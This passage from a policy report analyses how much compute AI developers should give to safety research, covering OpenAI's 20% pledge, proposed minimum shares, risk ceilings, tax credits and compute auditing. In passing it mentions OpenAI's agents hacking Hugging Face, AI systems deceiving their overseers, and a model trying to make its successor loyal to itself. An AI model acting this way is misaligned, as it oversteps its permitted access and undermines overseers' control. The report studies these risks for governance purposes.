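| Capability research has 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| Research pace is proportional to compute | 41.1% | Customers |
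| Service value grows with the fourth root of compute | 240% | Capability research |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no compute | 116% | Capability research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Customers give up 34.5% of service value | 106.5% | Capability research |

A threshold above 100 percent means that taking compute for safety from capability research loses less value than taking it from customers, however much compute customers could use. Capability research becomes the better source when customers have already given up a lot of compute, because each further chip taken from them loses more value. When safety research is unproductive, customers are the better source, because slowing capability research mostly adds months of exposure.

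Evidence on the two most influential inputs is mixed. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but about half in 2025. The 64 percent threshold lies between these estimates. Studies of demand for AI services suggest that extra compute quickly loses value to customers, which favors taking compute from capability research. But these studies measure short-run responses, and businesses may find more uses for cheap AI over time.

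In the baseline, whether safety compute comes from customers or capability research matters little for a small safety program and much more for a large one. If customers can use all the freed compute and lose 69.1 percent of service value, the best plan that takes compute only from customers leaves a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers that chance to 21 percent.

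### Promising a monthly limit on risk

A regulator could limit the danger directly instead of setting shares of compute. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the hazard and a deadline for capabilities. The ceiling, close to one the AI Futures Project has proposed, is 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Under the deadline, no capability may arrive more than 12 months late, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up.

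Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve that risk 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute in safety, so this would take at least 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the baseline assumes, the developer cannot keep both promises under any plan.

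Gan also constructs a plan that does keep them if productivity is at least 69 percent of the baseline. For the first 12 months, all compute goes to safety research. By then the developer has four times as many chips, so it can use 12.5 percent of them to repeat the original capability research schedule a year late. Safety gets the other 87.5 percent, and customers get nothing until month 30. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at the minimum productivity of 69 percent and 2 percent at the baseline. Nobody has found a plan that works between 57 and 69 percent, or shown that none exists.

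Over five years, customers lose 13 percent of the value of their services under this stricter plan, roughly 35 times the loss of about 0.4 percent under the compute-sharing plan. The 11.5 percent figure for the compute-sharing plan covers only the first 18 months, when services are worth far less.

If the regulator is confident that safety research is as productive as the baseline assumes, it can choose a plan under which customers lose less. The developer works only on safety for 7.5 months, then gives 21 percent of compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose 4.1 percent of five-year value, and the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Better evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore be valuable even before it made any model safer.

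A ceiling can increase risk if safety research is unproductive. Gan simulates a developer that slows down whenever it would exceed the ceiling and moves the freed compute to safety. When safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the developer finishes about 52 months late, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 95 percent because the monthly hazard, though low, lasts for years.

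### Why growth models favor spending more later

Models of long-run economic growth suggest that safety spending should rise over time. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes Charles Jones's 2016 model, in which a society gives up some growth for a better chance of survival as it gets richer. This shift is stronger when extra consumption loses value faster as wealth rises.

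In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply this idea to human extinction and similarly permanent disasters. Technology *A* determines the most that society could consume, and society consumes a fraction *x* of that maximum. The hazard is proportional to *A*<sup>α</sup>*x*<sup>β</sup>, with β larger than both α and 1. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling *A* doubles the hazard. Giving up 29 percent of possible consumption returns the hazard to its old level, and people can still consume 41 percent more than before.

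A poor society accepts new dangers because it needs the consumption, but as it grows richer it gives up more consumption for safety. Under good policy, the hazard can therefore rise and then fall, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. In an earlier draft, Aschenbrenner suggested that the world may now be near the peak, able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety.

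Stopping growth would not make the world safe if a constant hazard remained. A hazard of 0.1 percent a year leaves only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high. This is weak support for speeding up AI in particular because, according to the 2024 version, the basic result applies only when every technology that affects the risk speeds up together.

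Gan's model favors early safety work partly because it values customer services equally at every date, apart from a small discount, however rich society becomes. The danger in the model also ends after a fixed period, so safety knowledge gained late can reduce little of the risk. The two approaches are compatible, because a country could spend a growing share of its income on safety over several decades while each developer concentrated its extra safety research in the first year of a dangerous 18-month period.

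Waiting until society is richer to spend more on AI safety carries its own risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that the values of very capable AI systems may be locked in before people realize that growth is making extinction more likely. Society might then never make the shift toward safety that these models predict.

### How much the results depend on the assumptions

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent risk from the AI Futures Project's scenario, along with the judgment that strict safety rules could cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause and uses the 40 percent figure to calculate how productive safety research must be. If the pause would instead leave a 30 percent risk, the twelve-stage plan would lower the chance of catastrophe to 43 percent. If the pause would leave a 50 percent risk, the plan would lower the chance to 58 percent.

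The plan would barely reduce the risk if safety research were much less productive. At a quarter of the baseline productivity, with AI models just as dangerous, the full-speed risk is 97.9 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it only to 96.8 percent. Whether the starting risk is 75 or 25 percent matters less, since the twelve-stage plan removes about half of the cumulative hazard in either case. The model's most important input, how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of losing control of AI, is a guess because nobody has measured it.

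The assumption that danger ends when AI surpasses human experts may be even less realistic. Gan justifies it by suggesting that an AI still under control at that point could help make its successors safe. If state risk instead continued at its final level and declined only as safety knowledge grew, the constant plan would leave a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. If state risk continued at a quarter of that level, the plan would lower that chance from 96 to 85 percent.

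The model also includes only one developer and represents its rivals only through the 12-month deadline. It therefore can't show how they would respond, though race models such as that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that their response could change the risk substantially. In a race, taking compute for safety from customers has the advantage that every new capability still arrives on time. But customers who got less service could move to a less careful developer, whose extra revenue would pay for more capability research.

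## Pledges and proposals to set a minimum share

If every frontier developer had to give safety the same minimum share of its compute, a careful company would be less likely to lose customers to a careless one. No government appears to have required this. OpenAI pledged a share in 2023, and researchers have since proposed other shares, from 5 percent of compute to a third of research budgets.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

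In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023), OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a new Superalignment team. They wanted so much compute because they planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a very large scale. OpenAI gave no reason for choosing 20 percent. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

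OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the pledged amount would become a smaller share of its total compute as that total grew. The table assumes that OpenAI's compute triples every year, the rate at which it planned to raise its compute spending in 2026. It also generously counts the pledge as 20 percent of the 2023 amount every year.

| Date | OpenAI's compute (July 2023 = 100) | Pledged compute | Pledge as a share of the total |
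|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| July 2024 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% |
| July 2025 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| July 2026 | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% |
| July 2027 | 8,100 | 20 | 0.25% |

On the generous reading of 20 percent each year, the pledged compute would come to about 1.1 percent of everything OpenAI used over the four years. The team didn't know whether that reading was correct. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said nobody ever specified whether the pledge meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of it in the fourth. At 5 percent a year, the pledge would come to less than 0.3 percent of the four-year total.

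OpenAI also pledged the compute to aligning superintelligence, not to the Superalignment team alone, and said it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI could therefore count other teams' work toward the 20 percent.

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sutskever did not come back to work, and the sources agreed that nobody else on the team had enough influence to secure compute for it.

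Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team's work into broader research.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Leike's public account supports theirs. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still say it has time to keep the pledge. It does not appear to have published how much of the compute it has delivered.

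The pledge is easily confused with a later 20 percent figure from OpenAI. In August 2026 the company said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. That is one sixth of the new total only if the monitoring covers everything the company runs. The added compute is also for monitoring models at work, whereas the 2023 pledge was for research.

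### A third of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, more than OpenAI had pledged. *Science* published the final version on May 20, 2024, three days after Leike publicly criticized OpenAI.

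The reason given for choosing a third was that it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". That is only roughly true, because a company that spends a third of its research budget on safety and the rest on capabilities still spends twice as much on capabilities. The two amounts would be equal only if another third went to something else.

Their case for a large increase is stronger than their case for a third of the budget specifically. They argue that training bigger models will not by itself solve problems such as AI systems deceiving their overseers, and that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. They also point out that many of these problems have received little research, so some progress may be easy. But they acknowledge that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time. A third would be far too much if the research failed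 and perhaps too little if it worked well.

Bengio and colleagues also count more work as safety than Anthropic did for its 6 percent figure. Their list includes reducing bias, assessing risks to society, and building defenses against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks. A developer would report a higher share under their definition than under Anthropic's for the same work.

For the hypothetical company from the first section, a third of research compute would be $6 billion a year, while it now spends $1.08 billion on safety research. No frontier developer is known to have adopted the target. The proposal was a request, with no deadline and no body to check whether developers met the target.

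### Minimum shares for customers and published safety research

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, the most detailed proposal for minimum shares so far. Its authors call the ideas tentative and say they spent "the better part of a week" on them.

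Under the proposal, the federal government would require every US frontier developer to devote at least 70 percent of its compute to serving outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research whose results it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. These numbers are all examples, and none is derived from a model. The customer minimum would let companies keep earning money while reducing the compute available for building stronger models.

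| Use of compute | Hypothetical company now | Under the minimum shares |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $12bn (40%) | $21bn (70%) |
| Safety research | $1.08bn (3.6%) | $7.5bn (25%) |
| Capability research | $16.92bn (56.4%) | $1.5bn (5%) |

Most of the compute taken from capability research would go to customers, not to safety. The proposal is therefore a way to slow AI development as well as pay for safety research.

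The two minimums also work better together than a safety minimum alone. In Gan's race between three developers, a required 25 percent safety share led them to take compute from customers and put more into capability research. A 70 percent customer minimum would prevent that.

Publication is meant to spare regulators from deciding which research counts as safety. A company would have little reason to use its published share for capability research, because it would pay the full cost and give the benefit to its competitors. A company could also donate the compute to outside nonprofits that work on AI safety.

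But publication could make the research less useful. A safety team that had to publish its code might avoid experiments on the company's newest models, because publishing those experiments would reveal how the models work. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow exceptions that auditors approve. It would also start with a minimum of about 5 percent, so that companies would do little harm even if they spent all of it on capability research. The government would raise the minimum to about 25 percent once the rules were producing safety research without much capability research.

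The full minimums would apply when AI can automate all software engineering. Group members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. The group recommends testing a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent before then. Some members would also start slowing development aggressively now, while others see little or no benefit in starting so soon.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much the full minimums would slow development. If capability research's share of compute fell from 50 to 5 percent, that research would proceed at about 32 percent of full speed, and the dangerous period would last about 33 months instead of 18. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would also advance capability as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capability research. Under that assumption, the period would last about 28 months.

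The delay would therefore be 10 to 15 months. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped, so a delay at the upper end of that range might use up the whole American lead. The group responds that the United States could speed up again if China came close. It also argues that slower American progress would slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods.

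The AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on risk to a minimum share. For example, each company might be allowed a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside experts. A company could meet that limit by using a safer but more expensive type of model, which a compute minimum doesn't reward. A constant share also adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but the group thinks time is most valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can do more of the safety research.

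A minimum share would be harder for a government to abuse than a risk limit that depends on experts' judgment. With a risk limit, the government could pressure the experts to rate a company it disliked as dangerous. A required share of compute applies to every developer equally, and it would be easier to catch a company that ignored it.

### Slowing development without a fixed share

Later proposals from the industry contain no minimum share. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers must slow the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. AI's growing role in building its successors and the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face had convinced him that spending on safety was not enough by itself.

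Under Amodei's three-step plan, developers would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third step, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. OpenAI began similar arrangements with four organizations in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

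Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment research. He writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he proposes no fraction for the extra time. A company could slow its capability research, use the freed chips to serve customers, and do no more safety research than before. The delay would still give safety researchers some extra time, but it would help much less than if the chips had gone to safety research.

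IFP's report on automated AI research, written in response to the employees' letter, proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for them. If a developer crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, making models safer, or helping society withstand harm from AI.

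The condition could make agreement easier. Someone who doubts that AI will soon automate AI research expects no company to cross the threshold, so they give up little by supporting the rule. Someone who expects automation soon gets a rule that takes effect when the danger appears. Bengio and colleagues had recommended similar commitments, under which a company promises specific safety measures if its models reach specific capabilities.

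IFP sets no minimum for safety, so its rule, too, would let a company move everything to customer service. The rule also depends on a threshold that nobody has yet defined. If the threshold is too high, the danger could arrive before it is reached, and if it is too low, it would slow useful research.

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Their proposal concerns what a developer must achieve before going further, whatever the cost. In the same month, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, none of which is a spending share. They are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators,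 speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

### Tax credits and chip taxes

A government could also make safety work cheaper and let each company decide how much to do. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes a 25 percent tax credit for safety and security research in its *AI Security Tax Incentive*. ARI cites the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team as evidence that commercial pressure pushes safety aside. It describes OpenAI's 2023 pledge as 20 percent of the company's "compute budget", which is much more than OpenAI promised.

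To qualify for the credit, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings with some redactions, and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk. The credit would expire after ten years. Like Bengio and colleagues, ARI defines the work broadly. Its definition includes data privacy and human–AI collaboration.

The cost of the credit is unclear because the outline can be read in two ways. Suppose the hypothetical company raises its safety and security spending from $2.4 billion to $3 billion. If the credit applies only to the increase, the company receives $150 million. If it applies to all qualifying spending once the company exceeds the previous year's total, the company receives $750 million, which is more than the $600 million increase.

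A credit on only the increase in spending has a different weakness. An extra dollar spent this year earns the company 25 cents, but it also raises the amount the company must exceed next year. If spending keeps rising, next year's credit will be 25 cents smaller, so the company gains only by receiving the money a year early. At a 10 percent return, that is worth about 2 cents.

A company could also earn the credit by growing fast, without devoting a larger share of its spending to safety. If it quadrupled all of its spending, raising safety spending from $600 million to $2.4 billion, it would receive $450 million. A company with no taxable profit might receive nothing, since ARI's outline does not mention refunds.

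A 25 percent subsidy would be small compared with the harm that a developer ignores. In the earlier example of stolen model weights, the best amount for the developer to spend was $347 million, while the best amount for society was $1.31 billion. If the government paid a quarter of the cost, the developer would raise total spending to about $416 million. Reaching $1.31 billion would require a 90 percent subsidy, because outsiders would bear 90 percent of the damage.

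The government could instead tax AI chips, the idea Jones raised, and give the money to researchers who don't work for any developer. If the tax added 5 percent to the hypothetical company's compute costs, the company would pay $1.5 billion a year, more than it now spends on compute for safety research.

The tax would make compute more expensive for every purpose, so it would not by itself lead a company to favor safety over capability. Exempting chips used for safety research would encourage companies to favor safety, but tax officials would have to decide which research qualified. Gan also cites a finding by Guerreiro and colleagues that taxes are insufficient when developers disagree about the risk.

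A minimum share guarantees that a company spends at least a set fraction of its compute on safety, even if it has run out of good projects. A tax credit lets such a company stop spending, but the government can't be sure how much companies will spend, and one that cares little about safety may ignore the credit. A minimum share is therefore the better tool if the greatest danger comes from the least careful developer.

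### What the law requires

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act appears to require developers to spend any particular share on safety. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, both states require frontier developers to test their models and to publish a summary of the results and a framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks. Amodei describes these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation.

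OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal framework that draws on the three state laws. The framework's minimum requirements are risk evaluations and safeguards, public reports, yearly outside audits, incident reporting, security for unreleased model weights, whistleblower protections, and penalties for companies that don't comply. OpenAI proposes no minimum budget for any of these.

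Anthropic's federal proposal uses spending figures to help decide which companies its rules would cover. The rules would apply to companies that train models above a certain size and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The share of the research budget that goes to safety doesn't affect whether a company is covered.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, but it doesn't appear to set a percentage of spending either. The accompanying code of practice asks companies to provide appropriate staff, money and compute for managing these risks, but lets them judge what is appropriate. No US federal bill introduced in 2026 is known to require a minimum share of spending on safety.

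Lawmakers have good reason to regulate results and procedures before spending. A company can meet a spending requirement by funding ineffective work, while a requirement to secure model weights at least specifies a result. But lawmakers can't write such a requirement for problems that nobody knows how to solve, such as aligning AI systems much smarter than people, so a minimum share of spending makes most sense for research on those problems.

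### How the numbers compare with the models

None of these proposals derives its percentage from an economic model, but the Gordon–Loeb model can show how large the expected loss would have to be for each one to make sense. Where the model's ceiling of 37 percent of the expected loss holds, a sum is too large unless the expected loss is at least 2.7 times that sum. The table applies this test to the hypothetical company, treating the whole sum as new spending.

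| Minimum share | Share of all compute | Cost a year | Smallest expected loss that could justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's starting minimum | 5% | $1.5bn | $4.1bn a year |
| OpenAI's 20%, if it applied to current compute | 20% | $6bn | $16.3bn a year |
| Bengio and colleagues' third, applied to research compute | 20% | $6bn | $16.3bn a year |
| AI Futures Project's full minimum | 25% | $7.5bn | $20.4bn a year |

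These thresholds are low for society. A disaster costing $5 trillion would meet the highest one if it had a 0.4 percent chance of happening each year. For a company that could lose at most $400 billion before going bankrupt, as in Baker's example, the chance would have to be about 5 percent a year. A developer could therefore reasonably refuse to adopt a 25 percent share on its own even though society had good reason to require it. Meeting the threshold is necessary but not sufficient to justify the spending, because the research also has to work well enough to repay its cost.

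The one-third share that Bengio and colleagues propose is close to 37 percent only by coincidence, because theirs is a share of a research budget and the 37 percent is a share of the expected loss.

Gan's model comes closest to testing these proposals because it uses shares of compute. Its main plan allocates 14.8 percent to safety, and the model can support 30 percent or more if a catastrophe would be very damaging, so both 20 and 25 percent are within its range. However, if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, the model gives little reason to impose a minimum.

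The proposals' timing is harder to reconcile with the model. Gan's better plans start with a quarter or more of compute in safety research and later reduce it to 5 percent, while the AI Futures Project would start near 5 percent and rise to 25 percent. Both could be right if the government finished testing the lower minimum before AI automated software engineering, so that the full 25 percent applied from the start of the dangerous period. On the group's earliest median forecast, that period starts in 2027, which would leave about a year at most for the test.

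## Measuring and enforcing a minimum share

A government that set a minimum share would need to check that companies met it. Measuring a company's total compute is easier than finding out what the compute was used for. According to the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can measure operations per second, memory and the connections between devices, and only a few companies have enough computing power to matter. But these measurements don't show the purpose of the work, because a chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether a researcher is making a model safer or more capable.

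### Research that serves both purposes

InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022, did a great deal for both safety and capability. To make its language model GPT-3 do what users intended, OpenAI paid people to write and rank answers, then trained the model to produce the kind they preferred. The new model was more truthful and less toxic. It was also so much more useful that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT later that year.

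Much of today's training also makes models both more capable and safer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to write code and to be honest and harmless.

Suppose the hypothetical company from the first section uses $3 billion of its $18 billion of research compute for training of this kind, in addition to its $1.08 billion of safety research. Its safety share is 6 percent of research compute if none of that training counts as safety, 14 percent if half of it counts, and 23 percent if all of it does. To meet a 20 percent minimum, the company could move about $2.5 billion of compute into safety research, or it could count all of its existing training of this kind as safety, which it had little reason to do before the minimum existed. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure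 to become less reliable once people have a reason to hit a target.

Judging research by its results doesn't fully solve the problem. In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with their general capability. Scores on several tests, including a widely used test of truthfulness, closely tracked capability. A company could therefore report progress on those tests just by training a more capable model. More capable models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

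Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capability work that meets three conditions: regulators can slow AI progress by limiting the work it covers, companies can't escape those limits by reframing their projects, and experts can apply it consistently. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three but leave no room for safety research. Their definition is narrower but still errs toward counting too much as capability work, so it would probably cover InstructGPT.

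That caution suits a cap on capability research better than a safety minimum. If mixed projects earn no credit, a company has a reason to choose safety research with no commercial value, even when a mixed project would make its models safer. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need very little compute as negligible. InstructGPT gives some reason to doubt this, because training its largest version took less than 2 percent of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

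### Logging, classifying and auditing compute

Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job they run, including the type of chip, how long the job took and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log would also cover the code, the data and any AI agents the job started. For customer traffic, the log would show whether the company later trained on that traffic.

The company would then convert all its chip time into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Suppose it uses 100,000 old chips for safety research and 100,000 new ones, each four times as fast, for capability research. Safety has half of the chips but only a fifth of the computing power.

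Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers would separate capability work from everything else, and the company would estimate how much of its compute was idle. It would publish the split, its methods and an estimated error rate, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the disclosure.

The percentages below are Dean and Larsen's illustrations, not measurements of any company. The first column repeats the example from the first section, and the second shows the same company after it has moved compute away from capability research.

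| Use of compute (illustrative) | Full speed | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic later used in training | 2% | About 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Research with minimal effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Each disclosure would also describe about 30 projects that the company had not counted as capability research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 96 percent of the time. If only 2 percent did, a single sample would include one 45 percent of the time, but a year of samples almost certainly would. Recognizing a misclassified project would be harder than drawing one, because the company would write the descriptions.

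Dean and Larsen think companies could evade the basic version of their scheme too easily for it to verify a slowdown. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies were under heavy pressure to evade it.

If that means 6 percent of all compute, the scheme would work much better for capping capability research than for enforcing a small safety minimum. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capability work at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. With a 6-point error, the true share could be 21 percent, and in Gan's model research would then proceed about 18 percent faster than at the cap, which would weaken the policy but not defeat it. With the same error, a company reporting a 25 percent safety share might really devote 19 percent to safety, but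 one reporting 5 percent might devote nothing.

Penalties could make companies more careful about the figures they disclose, because a chief executive who could be liable for a false figure would want to be sure it was right. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then in financial reports or another channel with real liability.

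Clearer labels on published figures would also help. Accounts of Anthropic's disclosure disagree about what its 12 percent figure measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-led research's share of all research compute, while another account describes it as safety's share of AI-led research.

### Who controls the audit

The auditor needs access to the company and freedom to report what it finds. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry. But companies often attach conditions to access. METR could say whether its October findings depended on the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but readers could not judge that evidence themselves.

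Auditors may also soften their reports to keep their access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good relations with companies influenced its design. METR stands by what it published, but it let companies leave the pilot quietly, contested redactions only when it had a strong reason, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a second-hand account of a Reuters investigation, reports that both companies sought control over what independent auditors could publish. OpenAI defended cutting material as a way to protect confidential information. That concern is legitimate, but enforcing a minimum share would require auditors to name the companies that fell short. Auditors would depend less on the companies' goodwill if a regulator chose and paid them.

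### Counting only published research

Only published research would count toward the 25 percent minimum proposed by the AI Futures Project. The group doubts that a regulator could reliably judge the purpose of research, since most research probably has mixed purposes and the company knows more about it than the regulator does.

Requiring companies to publish their results would make it less profitable to disguise capability research as safety work. Suppose an experiment costs $100 million in compute and produces a training method worth $300 million to the company while rivals don't have it. If the company has to publish the method, rivals will adopt it, and competition will pass most of the benefit to customers. The company might keep only $60 million of the benefit, which is less than it spent on the experiment.

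This calculation is somewhat too favorable to the rule, because a company that has to meet a minimum must spend the $100 million of compute on published research and can't save it. If published safety research would earn the company only $20 million and published capability research $60 million, it would still make more from capability research. It would choose safety research only if helping its rivals by publishing capability research cost it more than the $40 million difference. Publication would at least let outsiders see what the company had chosen, and the AI Futures Project expects it to make flagrant violations easy to spot.

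Companies would have to publish all results and all code, except kinds of code that everyone had agreed in advance they could withhold, such as code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions case by case. Auditors would see the complete records and make sure the company published any capability progress. They would therefore still have to recognize capability research, but mostly in the records a company wanted to keep secret.

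The main drawback of counting only published work is that companies may keep their newest models out of published experiments. If a company studied deception in an older or smaller model instead, the findings might not apply to the newest one. Some safety results are also dangerous to publish. Detailed tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, or of how its safeguards fail, could help an attacker, so such work would need an exception to count.

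Publication would also pass any capability gains to foreign developers. The AI Futures Project recommends publishing all AI research under an international agreement, but considers it less desirable for the United States to do this alone.

The group thinks another version could work about as well as publication. Companies could keep their safety research private, while auditors checked its purpose and estimated how much each company would gain from using any capability findings in its frontier models. The government would adjust the minimum based on those gains. Companies could then study their newest models without helping rivals, but auditors would again have to classify the research.

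### Limiting spending or limiting risk

A regulator could avoid having to classify research by capping each company's risk of catastrophe, as estimated by outside experts. The AI Futures Project would prefer this to a minimum share.

Suppose a company catches one of its models trying to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to people. A minimum share would let the company keep using the model as long as enough compute went to safety research. Under a risk ceiling, the assessed risk would rise, and the company would probably have to withdraw the model until it fixed the problem. A ceiling also gives companies credit for precautions that need little research compute, such as naming a person with the authority to shut down a dangerous model.

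| | Minimum share | Risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| How a company complies | Uses enough compute for work that counts as safety | Keeps the assessed risk low by any means |
| What assessors must judge | Where the compute went and which work counts | How likely a catastrophe is in the coming months |
| Credit for research that may take years to pay off | Full | Little until it lowers current risk |
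| Main weakness | The research may not reduce risk | The estimate may be wrong |

Assessors would need about 25 years without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident, from a company's record alone, that its risk of one was below 1 percent a month, assuming the risk stayed constant. The US aviation regulator sets a much stricter limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, but aircraft engineers can test parts repeatedly and learn from past accidents. AI assessors would have to rely mainly on judgment.

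That judgment has little established science behind it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The evidence there included a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

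The AI Futures Project points out that METR's own Frontier Risk Report did not estimate the risk as a number, which a ceiling would require. The group suggests averaging the estimates of several assessors, with the same weights for every company. If three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 4 percent, the simple average is about 1.5 percent and the company fails a 1 percent ceiling. If the regulator used the median instead, the company would pass at 0.5 percent. When experts disagree this much, the choice of assessors and the method of combining their estimates can affect the result more than anything the company does.

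A limit on a measured property of the model would need less judgment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that this leaves out what models learn later through reinforcement learning and would push developers to do more reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested how much improvement such a limit might miss, using open-weight models, which anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, these models still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading private models.

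Spending is easier to measure than risk, but it's a weak sign that risk has fallen. One reason is that research needs labor as well as compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labor)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>.

If safety research followed the same equation, a company that raised its safety compute fivefold to meet a minimum would only about double its progress, unless it also assigned more people or AI agents to the work. A regulator that looked only at compute couldn't tell whether the company had done so. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking several measures, including the number of researchers and how they spend their time. They suggest that companies report commercially sensitive figures to governments confidentially, perhaps with only industry totals published.

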